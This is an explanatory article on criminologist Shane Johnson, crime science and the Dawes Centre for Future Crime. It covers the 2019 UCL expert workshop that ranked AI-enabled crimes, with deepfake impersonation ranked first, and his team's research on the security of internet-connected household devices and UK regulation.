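# Shane Johnson and the ranking of AI-enabled future crimes

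## Shane Johnson, crime science and the Dawes Centre for Future Crime

Shane Johnson is Professor of Future Crimes at University College London (UCL), where he directs the Dawes Centre for Future Crime. The centre's researchers study crimes that new technologies and social changes may make possible, and ways to prevent them. In February 2019 the centre funded and helped organise a workshop on AI-enabled crime, meaning crime that uses artificial intelligence as a tool, attacks an AI system, or depends on the victim's belief in AI. The experts who attended rated such crimes by how serious a threat they posed and put audio/video impersonation first. This category covers crimes that use deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or live imitations of real people. The experts' ordering, known as the UCL ranking, was published in 2020 in a paper that gives the total as eighteen categories but describes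 twenty.

"AI-enabled future crime", the *Crime Science* paper that reports the ranking, lists four authors, Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, and Johnson is not among them. According to its contributions statement, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin reviewed the literature and organised the workshop, Griffin designed the ranking analysis, and Caldwell and Griffin wrote the text. In *AI enabled future crime*, a UCL guest post for the Police Foundation, Greatrix (2020) names Lewis Griffin as lead investigator. Johnson's centre supplied the grant, and he spoke for the centre when UCL announced the results on 4 August 2020. In the press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), he described the study as the first in a series on crime threats from new technology and said that policy makers need to know of such threats before new "crime harvests" occur. That phrase comes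 from crime science, the field in which Johnson has spent most of his career.

### From burglary maps to future crime

Johnson trained as a psychologist. He took his bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate at the University of Liverpool, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Shane D. Johnson*. CREST's *Shane Johnson*, a profile from a British centre for research on security threats, says he was then a senior research fellow and later a lecturer in forensic psychology at Liverpool. At UCL he became a professor and director of the Dawes Centre. The Home Office Science Advisory Council's *Member Biographies* (2022) list him among the scientists advising Britain's interior ministry. REPHRAIN's *Shane Johnson* (2023), from a research centre on online harms, mentions a seat on a Max Planck Institute's advisory board and a Chief Constable's commendation for his work on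 what reduces crime.

Some of his earlier research was about predicting where burglaries would happen next. In *Prospective Hot-Spotting*, Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004) presented a way to map future crime from individual past events. A conventional hot-spot map shades the areas where many crimes have happened, and may give last year's burglary as much weight as last week's. But burglars often return to a neighbourhood soon after a success there. Their method therefore raises the estimated risk for homes around each recorded burglary, most of all for the nearest homes and in the first weeks, after which the extra risk fades. Adding up these increases for each small patch of the map gives a forecast.

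The method needs records of past burglaries, and it cannot map a type of crime that has never been recorded. Ken Pease, the third author, had already noted that nobody recorded a car theft in the 1850s. Paul Ekblom, then a Home Office researcher, repeated the remark in *Future Imperfect*, an article of winter 2001/02. He argued that forecasts from trends and economic cycles can say something general, such as "expect more property crime", but miss developments that break with past patterns. One of his examples is a borough that introduces wheelie bins. Data on earlier burglaries would not have shown that burglars would use the bins to climb garden walls, and then to store the loot until they could collect it safely.

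The criminologist Ronald Clarke gave similar advice in the early 2000s, as Johnson recalls in a piece that he and Kate Bowers, his co-author on the burglary paper, contributed to Rutgers' *Clarke Tribute* in 2025. Clarke thought that they should perhaps take less interest in burglary and more in new offences such as online crime. Bowers and Johnson present the Dawes Centre as a continuation of Clarke's legacy and credit him with a central part in founding crime science at UCL.

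### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Crime science studies how crimes are committed, in order to prevent them, rather than why people become offenders. This subject was unpopular when Clarke began. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, quotes Edwin Sutherland, whom many regard as the father of criminology, as saying that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation affects crime. (Sutherland later changed his mind, in a paper that few people read.) Clarke came to the opposite view by studying young people who ran away from training schools, which were residential institutions for young offenders. The schools' environments and regimes explained the absconding better than the absconders' personalities and backgrounds did.

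Clarke and his colleagues at the Home Office published *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976, but they stopped short of calling opportunity a cause of crime. Clarke attributes this to conceptual confusion and timidity. He and Marcus Felson did not make the claim outright until 1998.

A crime opportunity is a set of circumstances that makes a particular crime possible and worth attempting. Removing an opportunity prevents some offences altogether if opportunities help to cause crime, but only moves them elsewhere if opportunities merely affect when and where a determined person offends. Clarke also stressed that opportunities are specific to each type of crime, so the circumstances that favour bank robbery have little in common with those that favour rape. Opportunities also exist on several scales. For burglary, they include a society in which most people work away from home, a housing estate with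 coin-fed fuel meters in every home, and a single badly secured door.

The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* explains two theories that support this way of thinking. Under rational choice theory, offenders weigh likely reward against risk when deciding whether and how to offend. Routine activities theory holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, which may be a person or something as simple as a lock.

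Situational crime prevention, the practical side of the field, reduces crime by changing products, places and services so that offending becomes less attractive. It uses five methods, which a supermarket's self-service tills can illustrate. A gate that opens only when a customer scans a receipt increases the effort of stealing. A camera above the till increases the risk. A tag that spoils a garment when forced off reduces the reward. Reliable tills remove provocations such as long queues and false alarms. An on-screen prompt, "Have you scanned everything?", removes the excuse of having forgotten. The shop can take all these measures without knowing anything about a thief's upbringing.

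### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

The standard criticism is displacement, the idea that an offender stopped in one place will commit the crime in another, or that the crime will take another form. The early evidence was mixed. When England required steering-column locks on new cars only, thieves moved to older cars. Germany required them on all cars, and theft fell at once and stayed down.

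Clarke's later evidence is stronger. Germany began enforcing a motorcycle helmet law in 1980, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, would be conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Over the same period, annual car thefts rose by about 6,000, while bicycle thefts rose and then fell below their starting level. If the motorcycle thieves had simply switched vehicles, annual thefts of other vehicles should have risen by nearly 99,000.

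Clarke's best-known case concerns suicide, where one might expect determination to matter most. In 1958, domestic gas accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then moved to gas with less and less carbon monoxide to reduce costs, and by 1977 gas accounted for 8 of 3,944 suicides. Clarke reports little displacement to other methods, although his figures show suicides by other methods rising from 2,661 to 3,936 over the two decades. More than half of that rise came before 1963, when gas deaths had barely begun to fall. Between 1963 and 1975, annual gas deaths fell by 2,345 while annual deaths by other methods rose by 324. There may have been some substitution, but most of the people who would have died by gas seem not to have killed themselves another way.

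Two other cases are closer to ordinary crime prevention. In Liverpool, 3,178 lockable gates across the alleys behind terraced houses saved £1.86 in burglary costs for every pound spent in their first year. There was little sign of displacement, and burglary also fell in nearby streets without gates, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the United States, phone companies changed their systems to stop criminals from cloning mobile phones, a fraud that cost up to $800 million a year at its peak in 1996. Few fraudsters switched to the next most common method, obtaining service with false identity papers. Clarke also cites a review of 102 evaluations of situational prevention: 68 found no displacement, none found that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and 39 found diffusion of benefits.

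Clarke was the leading advocate of the approach, and he chose the individual cases. The review is stronger evidence, but researchers find displacement only where they look for it. A study of neighbouring streets would probably miss a burglar who switched to online fraud. Johnson has not treated the matter as closed. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) includes a 2023 paper he co-authored on street lighting and vehicle crime, and according to its title, displacement "Remains a Concern".

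This may not all carry over to crime committed through computers, where displacement ought to be easier because an offender can try another target without going anywhere. The phone-cloning case is encouraging, but it is only one case. Research Data Australia's *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, a project description, notes that situational prevention has had limited use against cybercrime. It adds that it is hard to tell whether existing security controls reduce opportunities at all, because nobody has matched them to the techniques of crime prevention. The claim that removing opportunities prevents AI-enabled crime is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, mostly from physical crimes.

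### Crime harvests and the case for acting early

If opportunity causes crime, a new product may also create a new kind of crime. A crime harvest is a wave of offending that exploits a weakness in a new product or service before the weakness is fixed. Ekblom credits the term to Pease, in a 2001 paper on design, and uses the mobile phone to illustrate the usual sequence. Designers give no thought to crime, thieves find the product attractive, and manufacturers then try to add security when millions of people already have the product.

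Ekblom ranked waiting for the harvest as the worst response, scanning for the first signs of a new offence and spreading the alert quickly as better, and anticipating the offence as best. He reasoned that offenders and preventers are in an arms race, so knowledge of what works in prevention loses its value over time. Two decades later, in the webinar that OSPAs' *Horizon scanning* (2022) summarises, he was still arguing for anticipation because a meaningful response to a new crime is rarely quick.

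Johnson's version puts more weight on the slowness of governments. Bowers and Johnson write in *Facing the Future of Crime* that offenders exploit opportunities considerably faster than governments can legislate. Their example is connected devices such as smart doorbells, which were on sale before the UK introduced security legislation for them. In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, Johnson (2024) calls universities and the police reactive as well as governments. To illustrate the consequences of reacting late, he cites estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales that online fraud and related offences now account for as many crimes as "traditional" offences do.

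Acting early has drawbacks. Ekblom accepted that foresight is never perfect and that false alarms can be expensive, as can being caught unawares. The benefits of acting early are also hard to prove. If a warning persuades a manufacturer to fix a product, the predicted crimes never happen, and nobody can show that they would have happened otherwise.

Ekblom wanted something more disciplined than speculation. He proposed that analysts "think thief", using a checklist of eleven immediate causes of crime. For any new product or policy they would ask, for instance, whether it gives offenders new tools or skills, makes targets more exposed, helps offenders cover their tracks, or discourages people who might intervene. The British government had already tried something similar. A crime prevention panel in its Foresight programme looked about twenty years ahead for new threats, and recommended building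 up hard science in crime prevention. Ekblom concluded that looking ahead occasionally was not enough, and that the work needed a permanent, systematic capacity.

### How the Dawes Centre works

The Dawes Centre is one attempt to provide it. Its money came from the Dawes Trust, a private charity set up under the will of Christopher John Dawes, who died in 1999. The Trust's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025) gives its purpose as "the fighting of crime including organised crime". Webster, in *Charitable trust funding in the justice sector*, credits the Trust with more than £28 million of funding between 2011 and 2026 and calls it instrumental in establishing the centre. The centre was therefore founded between 2011 and the AI workshop of February 2019. Webster describes the funders as unusually informal people who took proposals without a template, questioned applicants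 in person, and came to favour research on emerging crime that could change policy.

The Dawes Trust (2024) set aside £200,000 for the centre for the year to June 2025. It committed £250,000 for the following year, plus £37,233 for a "Kite Mark Scheme" under the centre's name. The Trust owed no donations after 30 June 2026 and planned to wind up that year, so the centre's later work depends on other funders.

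The centre's method is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new ways to commit crime. UCL researchers began with a broad systematic review that used theories from crime science to identify emerging technologies with implications for crime. Work on a single technology usually starts with a scoping review of existing research on its misuse. People from universities, industry, the police and government then discuss the possible crimes at a meeting called a "sandpit".

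The AI workshop was one of these, and a parallel exercise on cryptocurrency took place in 2019. *Crypto-currency enabled future crime* (Akartuna, 2021) describes how experts identified seven risks and scored them on harm, criminal profit, feasibility and difficulty of defeat. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, scored high on all four. Bitcoin cash machines, which criminals can use to launder money, scored high on everything except difficulty of defeat, because the experts thought identity checks would largely solve the problem. Fake investment schemes scored low on feasibility because they need a lot of money to set up. A single overall score would have hidden these differences, which matter when deciding what to do first. The centre then funded doctoral projects on money laundering and terrorist financing, on detecting cryptocurrency fraud at scale, and on the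 evidence that prosecutors need.

The format has changed with the subject. In *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues used the nominal group technique, in which participants write down ideas separately before discussing and ranking them. This keeps the most confident speaker from setting the agenda. *Social robotics and crime sandpit event*, a notice from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, invited members to a two-day meeting in December 2024 that was meant to produce both crime scenarios and countermeasures. The organisers encouraged a mixture of backgrounds and did not require participants to be experts in every area.

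All these exercises rely on expert judgement instead of the crime records behind Johnson's burglary maps. While a burglary forecast can be checked against the next month's burglaries, a sandpit's forecast may take a decade to check, and until then its value depends heavily on who took part. Greatrix acknowledges this about the AI exercise, calling its results "necessarily speculative" and a reflection of the participants' thinking.

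## How the 2019 workshop ranked twenty AI-enabled crimes

Before the workshop, the organisers of the UCL ranking collected real and predicted examples of AI-related crime from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture. They included fiction because they thought it reflected current anxieties. Using such varied sources widened the range of crimes considered, but it also meant that a crime could reach the list because it made a good story.

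Some examples were ways to defeat an AI system, such as breaking into a phone with a face-recognition lock. Others involved using AI to commit a crime, such as blackmail with a deepfake video, or to prevent one, such as spotting fraudulent trades. The organisers put the examples into slides for the delegates and built four workshop sessions from them: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software.

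Thirty-one delegates attended the two-day residential workshop in February 2019. Fourteen were academics, seven worked in the private sector (AI technology, finance and retail) and ten came from public bodies, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisers invited people with interest and expertise in AI and future crime. UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, described all 31 as having expertise in AI. That is a stronger claim, since a specialist in retail crime may know fairly little about what software can do.

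The delegates considered crimes up to 15 years ahead, to about 2034. The acts did not have to be illegal yet, because the organisers assumed the law could adapt.

### Four ratings for each crime

Each themed session opened with a briefing on the technology and its possible misuse. The delegates then worked in six groups of four to six people from different backgrounds. They rated the crimes the organisers had prepared and any others they thought of.

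They rated each crime on four dimensions. Harm covered damage to victims and society, including financial loss to one person, terror and weaker trust in public institutions. Criminal profit was how far the crime achieved the offender's aim, whether money, terror or damage to a reputation. Achievability was how feasible the crime was, given the technology, data and skill it needed. Defeatability was how hard the crime was to prevent, detect or make unprofitable, so despite the name, a high score meant the crime was hard to stop. To judge defeatability, the organisers suggested asking whether a company such as Google could stop the crime without bothering anyone, or whether every computer user in the world would need a biometric scanner.

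The groups had to rate each of the four criteria separately. When they rated harm, for instance, they assumed the crime had succeeded and did not lower its rating for being unlikely.

The delegates rated the crimes using a simplified form of Q-sorting, a technique that William Stephenson described in 1953. People rank items by placing them on a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. Each group had four grids, one for each dimension. A grid had 16 squares in seven columns, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares from left to right. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it further to the right the worse it was, moving the notes around as new crimes came up. Only one crime could be rated the most harmful, but crimes in the middle could share a column, so the groups didn't have to rank every crime against the others.

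The grid compares crimes only with each other. A crime in the middle column for harm may be very harmful, but no more so than most of the others. The grid also has only 16 squares, too few for twenty crimes. If each group kept one set of grids, as the published description suggests, then every group left out at least four of the final twenty, and some of the averages come from fewer than six groups.

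### From sticky notes to a severity score

After the workshop, the organisers scored the seven columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes they considered similar enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged each crime's scores across the groups. They then standardised the averages so that each dimension had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A harm score of 1.0 therefore means that a crime was rated one standard deviation more harmful than the average crime on the list.

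They combined the four scores with this formula:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad its effects would be. The formula takes the smaller sum, so a crime scores high only if both sums are high. The ratings below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Severity |
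|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Crime B is by far the most harmful, but it ranks second because it is fairly easy to stop. Raising its harm score from 2.0 to 3.0 would not change its severity, but raising its defeatability from −1.0 to 0.5 would lift its severity to 1.0. A very harmful crime can therefore sit well down the UCL ranking.

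Taking the smaller of the two sums works with negative scores, whereas the more familiar method of multiplying likelihood by impact does not. If the sums were multiplied, an unlikely and fairly harmless crime with −2 for both would get +4, the same as a likely and damaging crime with +2 for both. But the minimum does not reflect the size of the larger sum.

Finally, to avoid false precision, the organisers sorted the crimes into eight levels, which contained 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes, from the most serious level to the least.

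### The results

In the table, level 1 is the most serious, and crimes on the same level are tied. The last column gives the ratings that the published paper reports in words. These ratings do not cover all four dimensions for every crime.

| Concern | Level | Crime | What it involves | Ratings in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Audio/video impersonation | Faking a real person's voice or image | High on all four; profit the least high |
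| High | 2 | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Terrorist attacks without a driver | High harm and achievability; moderate profit; low defeatability |
| High | 2 | Tailored phishing | Automated scam messages to suit each victim | Harm just above average; the rest high |
| High | 3 | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Causing power cuts, gridlock or food shortages | High harm, profit and defeatability; lower achievability |
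| High | 3 | Large-scale blackmail | Searching personal data for many people's secrets | High profit and defeatability; average harm; fairly low achievability |
| High | 3 | AI-authored fake news | Mass-producing false stories | Profit below average; the rest above |
| Medium | 4 | Military robots | Criminals or terrorists obtaining battlefield machines | High harm and profit, but speculative because of military secrecy |
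| Medium | 4 | Snake oil | Selling bogus services as AI | High profit and achievability; low defeatability |
| Medium | 4 | Data poisoning | Corrupting the data from which an AI system learns | Harmful and profitable; low achievability |
| Medium | 4 | Learning-based cyber attacks | Probing many computer systems at once for weaknesses | Harmful and profitable; achievability uncertain |
| Medium | 5 | Autonomous attack drones | Attacks by drones that need no pilot | High harm; low defeatability |
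| Medium | 5 | Online eviction | Getting people locked out of essential online services | Low profit |
| Medium | 5 | Tricking face recognition | Passing as someone else, or sharing one passport photo | Harm and profit below average |
| Medium | 5 | Market bombing | Trading so as to damage a market or currency | High harm and profit; low achievability |
| Low | 6 | Bias exploitation | Gaming search results or recommendations | No separate ratings reported |
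| Low | 6 | Burglar bots | Sending small robots into homes | Low harm, profit and defeatability |
| Low | 6 | Evading AI detection | Hiding evidence from police software | Low harm and profit; doubtful achievability; high defeatability |
| Low | 7 | AI-authored fake reviews | Praising or attacking products | Low harm and profit |
| Low | 7 | AI-assisted stalking | Monitoring a person through phone or social media data | Low harm |
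| Low | 8 | Forgery | Selling fake art or music | Lowest overall |

The groups of six, eight and six crimes add up to twenty, but the paper's abstract and its account of the analysis both refer to 18 without explaining the difference.

Audio/video impersonation ranked first because none of its four ratings was low. Delegates imagined fraudsters posing as a couple's son or daughter on a video call, callers talking their way into secure systems, and fake footage of politicians. In 2019 forgers could already make convincing fakes that followed a fixed script, and the organisers expected live fakes to come next. Greatrix adds that criminals in Mexico had already tried impersonating relatives, using actors instead of AI. Profit was the lowest of the four ratings because individuals looked like easier targets than institutions and the effect of political fakes was uncertain. The crime was also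 rated hard to defeat. Software could detect some fakes but might not always be able to, and fakes can spread through many uncontrolled routes.

The case for ranking driverless vehicles highly started from attacks by human drivers in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017. With no need to recruit drivers, one terrorist could use driverless cars to carry out several attacks, perhaps at the same time. Barriers and traffic restrictions would stop a driverless car as well as any other, so delegates gave the attacks a low defeatability rating. They rated the attacks as highly achievable, even though fully driverless cars were not yet available and the organisers expected an attacker to need more skill than before to override the safety systems. Under the severity formula, a crime with low defeatability needed a high achievability rating to come near the top.

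Phishing is sending a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, to obtain passwords or install harmful software. In 2019 a phisher could send one generic message to millions of people or spend time researching a single target. With AI, a phisher might be able to research everyone on the list and learn from the responses which wording worked best. Workshop participants rated the harm only slightly above average, since the usual aim is money, but they considered the crime profitable, feasible and hard to stop.

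Snake oil is the sale of products or services falsely presented as AI. The press release gives security screening and targeted advertising as examples. The fraud is extremely achievable because the buyer only has to believe that the product works, but education and due diligence ought to defeat it.

Burglar bots would enter through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open a door. They looked more feasible than most criminal robots because their job is so limited, but that also limits the damage they could do. A cage behind the letterbox would keep them out. Stalking was also rated low for harm because, although the organisers called it extremely damaging to the victim, they saw no meaningful way for one offender to do it to large numbers of people.

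Forgery ranked last. AI could imitate a great painter's style in a digital image, but it could not produce a canvas that would satisfy an auction house, and the art world has centuries of experience with fakes. This is a good argument about paintings, but the category also included music, which has no canvas to inspect.

### How far to trust the order

Thirty-one invited people, most of them based in Britain, produced this ranking, and another thirty-one might have produced a different one. The four authors acknowledge that current events shaped the discussions and that some of the concerns may turn out to be "transient or parochial". For example, during the workshop, a story broke about an AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the authors cite it to support rating fake news as highly achievable.

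The Dawes Centre's later study of crime in the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds, gives some idea of how much the choice of experts matters. In 2022 Gómez-Quintero and colleagues asked two panels to rate the same 30 crimes. One panel came mostly from Britain and mainland Europe, and the other consisted almost entirely of police officers from 16 countries. Their risk scores had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the broad pattern doesn't depend heavily on the panel, although both panels heard versions of the same presentations, which probably brought their scores closer together. Scores for individual crimes could still differ widely. Burglary using data from headsets and sensors scored 21 out of 100 with the first panel, the lowest of all, and 41 with the second.

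It is harder to tell how far the 2019 delegates agreed. Each group gave one joint rating per crime and dimension, so there were at most six ratings to compare, which the authors say was too few for a detailed analysis. They report averages and the spread of the middle half of the ratings. Joint ratings also hide dissent within a group, because its members have to settle on one number. In the metaverse study, people rated alone and anonymously, and stated their confidence in each answer. The first panel's average for the achievability of child grooming was 8.2 out of 10, but two members gave it the lowest possible score, one of them with no confidence in the answer.

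The severity formula gives all four dimensions equal weight, and standardising the scores may give some dimensions more influence than they deserve. If the groups disagree about achievability, for example, their scores partly cancel out and the averages bunch together near zero. Standardising spreads the averages out again, so achievability counts as much as a dimension on which all the groups agreed. The authors say that they did not know how to weight the dimensions and that the result is "only broadly indicative".

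Adding profit to harm is the most doubtful choice, because an offender's gain is not a further injury to anyone. Profit attracts offenders, which is a reason to count it towards likelihood instead. When profit and harm are added, a high profit can make up for a low harm. One example from the centre's cryptocurrency workshop is the pump-and-dump scheme, in which a trader buys a cryptocurrency to push up its price and then sells at a profit. According to Akartuna, the experts rated this crime low on harm and high on everything else. For the metaverse study, Gómez-Quintero and colleagues replaced profit with frequency, and calculated risk as harm multiplied by frequency.

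A related problem is that terror counts twice, as harm to the public and as profit to the terrorist. This must have raised the ranking of driverless vehicles, whose moderate profit rating depends on treating terror as the goal. "AI-enabled future crime" concedes that harm and profit mean different things for a large terrorist attack and for embezzlement, but does not correct for the difference.

The ranking's most important practical weakness is its low harm ratings for crimes against one person. The workshop paper acknowledges that delegates tended to rate severe harm to individuals below harm to large numbers of people, even when the latter was slighter or poorly defined. But a thousand stalkers with one victim each are also a large problem, and none of the four dimensions measures how often a crime will happen. In the metaverse study, where risk depended on frequency as well as harm, the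 first panel's scores put harassment fifth and stalking ninth out of 30. Harassment may be unusually easy in virtual worlds, so this does not prove that the 2019 delegates were wrong about stalking in general.

Members of the public seem to worry about it too. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, an analysis of survey data from the Australian Institute of Criminology, lists the use of AI to track people's location among respondents' greatest concerns, along with break-ins to their devices or accounts and attempts to manipulate or impersonate them. Worry is a poor measure of severity, but it does suggest that people who imagine themselves as victims care less about whether a crime can be committed on a large scale.

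The categories also vary greatly in breadth, which the authors say made comparison difficult. A burglar bot is one gadget with one purpose, while audio/video impersonation covers family fraud, break-ins to secure systems and political manipulation. A group could therefore think of the worst version of impersonation when rating harm and the easiest when rating achievability, and some of impersonation's lead may come from this breadth. The authors hoped the coarse grid would reduce the problem, but it only blurs small differences between crimes and doesn't make the categories more alike.

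### Where prevention might pay

The authors offer some advice on using the results, although the workshop did not aim to design countermeasures. They compare harm with defeatability and suggest that the most promising targets for countermeasures are crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Driverless vehicles and attack drones fit this description, since physical barriers work against both. Such barriers are a traditional form of situational crime prevention, and a town could install them without waiting to see whether attackers will use AI.

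By the same reasoning, work against the top-ranked crime, impersonation, is unlikely to bring quick results. The authors thought the only effective defence might be for people to change their behaviour, for example by generally distrusting video. They counted that distrust as a harm in itself, because it would also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

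## Johnson's own studies of crime and new technology, up to 2026

Johnson's own research has mostly dealt with household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, televisions and thermostats, which are often sold with weak security. This problem is easier to solve than deepfakes because manufacturers could fix much of it before selling the devices. It is also the subject on which his research was most closely connected to the law.

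In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over cameras and home routers that still had their factory-set login details, then used them together to send online services, including Netflix and Twitter, more requests than they could handle. Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, call it the first known case of attackers using household devices in this way. The attacks harmed the online services rather than the cameras' owners, which is part of the problem because few people will pay extra for a camera to protect an online service.

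### Attacks on devices, and the advice in their manuals

An early review by Johnson's group found that internet-connected consumer devices could help offenders commit crimes such as burglary, stalking and domestic violence. Johnson later co-authored *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues, 2025), which covers the newer literature. A systematic review uses fixed search terms and inclusion rules so that other researchers can repeat it. The team searched six databases in July 2025, found 12,705 records and kept 543 studies. These studies cover crimes including fraud, identity theft, domestic abuse and cryptojacking (secretly using someone else's device to generate cryptocurrency).

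Of the 543 studies, 253 dealt with attacks, and the reviewers sorted these by the strength of their evidence. Researchers had carried out the attack in a laboratory in 112 studies and simulated it on a computer in 51. Another 85 relied on the opinions of experts, users or the authors themselves. Only five, about 2%, took place in real-world settings, which didn't surprise the reviewers because breaking into devices there raises ethical problems. The literature therefore provides much better evidence that an attack can work than of how often anyone tries it.

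Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson (2019), in *What security features and crime prevention advice is communicated*, tested whether buyers could avoid the least secure devices by reading about them first. They collected the manuals and support pages for 270 devices from 220 manufacturers. On average the material mentioned about four security features, most often account management and software updates, and it rarely included advice on how owners could protect themselves. University College London's *Digital technologies for societal security*, a submission to the national assessment of university research, adds that none of the manufacturers stated how long they would supply security updates. Only 5% explained how they would protect data stored on remote servers.

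The study examined documents, not devices, so some products may have been safer than their manuals suggested, although a buyer would have had no way of knowing this.

### Would buyers pay for security?

Manufacturers have little reason to spend money on security if customers won't pay for it. In the willingness-to-pay study, Blythe, Johnson and Manning asked 971 British adults how much more they would each pay for a more secure version of one device, such as a smart watch costing about £230. Some participants considered a version with 50% fewer security incidents a year, and others considered one with 90% fewer.

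On average, people offered an extra £25 for a £40 router, £64 for a £160 security camera, £50 for a £180 thermostat, £73 for a £230 watch and £69 for a £500 television. The extra amount was 62.5% of the router's price but only 14% of the television's. The researchers suggest that people care most about routers because a router is the gateway to the home network. That may be true, but people offered the smallest sum for the router, and even a modest sum is a large share of £40.

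People did not offer significantly more for a 90% reduction than for a 50% one. If their answers measured what security was worth to them, they should have offered more for the larger reduction. The researchers thought the sample might have been too small, or that participants could not judge the offer without knowing the initial risk. Participants may also have named a sum to express general approval of security. And they may have overstated what they would pay, as people sometimes do when they don't actually have to pay.

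A second experiment came closer to real shopping. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 British adults and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. The rest made 20 choices each, ten for each of two types of device. Each time they could buy nothing or pick one of three products, which differed in price, features and whether they carried a security label. The researchers tested seven labels but showed each participant only one.

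The table gives the average odds ratio for each label. A ratio of 3 means the label tripled the odds of a participant choosing a device, compared with the same device without a label.

| Label | Average odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Information label: long support period, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 |
| Information label: long support period, no data sharing | 5.21 |
| Grade A, on a scale from A to G | 3.56 |
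| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Information label: short support period, data shared with third parties | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

Premium features had a larger effect, with an average ratio of 11.8, but participants would pay about as much for the two best information labels as for premium features on every product except televisions. Age, gender and existing security habits made no consistent difference.

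The results for the poor labels are less encouraging. A label saying that the manufacturer would soon stop supporting the device and would share the owner's data still doubled the odds of choosing it. A manufacturer could therefore gain by putting a poor label on a device, at least while its competitors had none. The experiment can't show what would happen if every product had a label, because no participant saw a grade A beside a grade D. It does offer some reassurance that labels would not make people complacent, since participants on average still put the chance that someone could hack a grade A device at 43%, compared with 63% for grade G.

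### UK law and the influence of the research

Since 29 April 2024, UK law has set minimum security requirements for consumer products that connect to the internet. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2024), the duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023) ban common or easily guessed default passwords. They also require manufacturers to tell people how to report security problems and to state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* puts the penalty for serious breaches at £10 million or 4% of the company's revenue.

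The password rule came more than seven years after the attacks and deals with the weakness that Mirai exploited. It does less against Reaper, a successor discovered in 2017, which exploits known software flaws instead of guessing passwords. Updates can fix such flaws, but the regulations only require a manufacturer to state how long it will supply them and set no minimum period.

University College London (UCL) says that work by Johnson's team on consumers and the information available to them had "a fundamental impact on UK policy". However, UCL was describing its own achievements in a submission to its assessors, and the published version omits part of the supporting text. The example it gives is from Canada, where a group that included the Canadian government discussed the team's publications at length in its reports on securing connected devices. The submission also says that the team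 wrote a rapid evidence review for the UK department responsible for the policy. It names three other UCL researchers, but not Johnson, as members of that department's expert advisory group.

The dates suggest that the three legal requirements did not come from the studies of manuals and consumers. The UK government published a voluntary code of practice in October 2018. Its top three guidelines, listed in a government report on the costs of regulation, cover default passwords, reporting of vulnerabilities and the length of support, as the law does. The manuals study came out the following year and used the code as its standard.

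The research could still have helped persuade ministers to make the code compulsory, since it showed that manufacturers told buyers very little and that buyers seemed to care. Officials probably knew of it, because the UK government's *Framing the nature and scale of cyber security vulnerabilities* includes a chart of what people would pay for greater security, as a percentage of product price, with a caption that closely resembles one in the willingness-to-pay study. But the regulations do not require a security label, which was the subject of the team's largest experiment.

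### Looking ahead to biotechnology and the metaverse

Johnson's group could study household devices by reading the manuals of products already on sale and asking consumers what they would choose and pay. There was much less material to study on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms to do useful things. In *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology*, Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2020) found 794 records about its possible misuse, but had 15 studies left after removing duplicates and screening the rest. Six demonstrated an attack by experiment, and the other nine were speculative and drew on expert opinion.

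From these 15 studies the reviewers identified eight potential types of crime, including illegal gene editing, making drugs at home and genetic blackmail. Victims of genetic blackmail cannot change their genes after a thief has copied the data, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card number.

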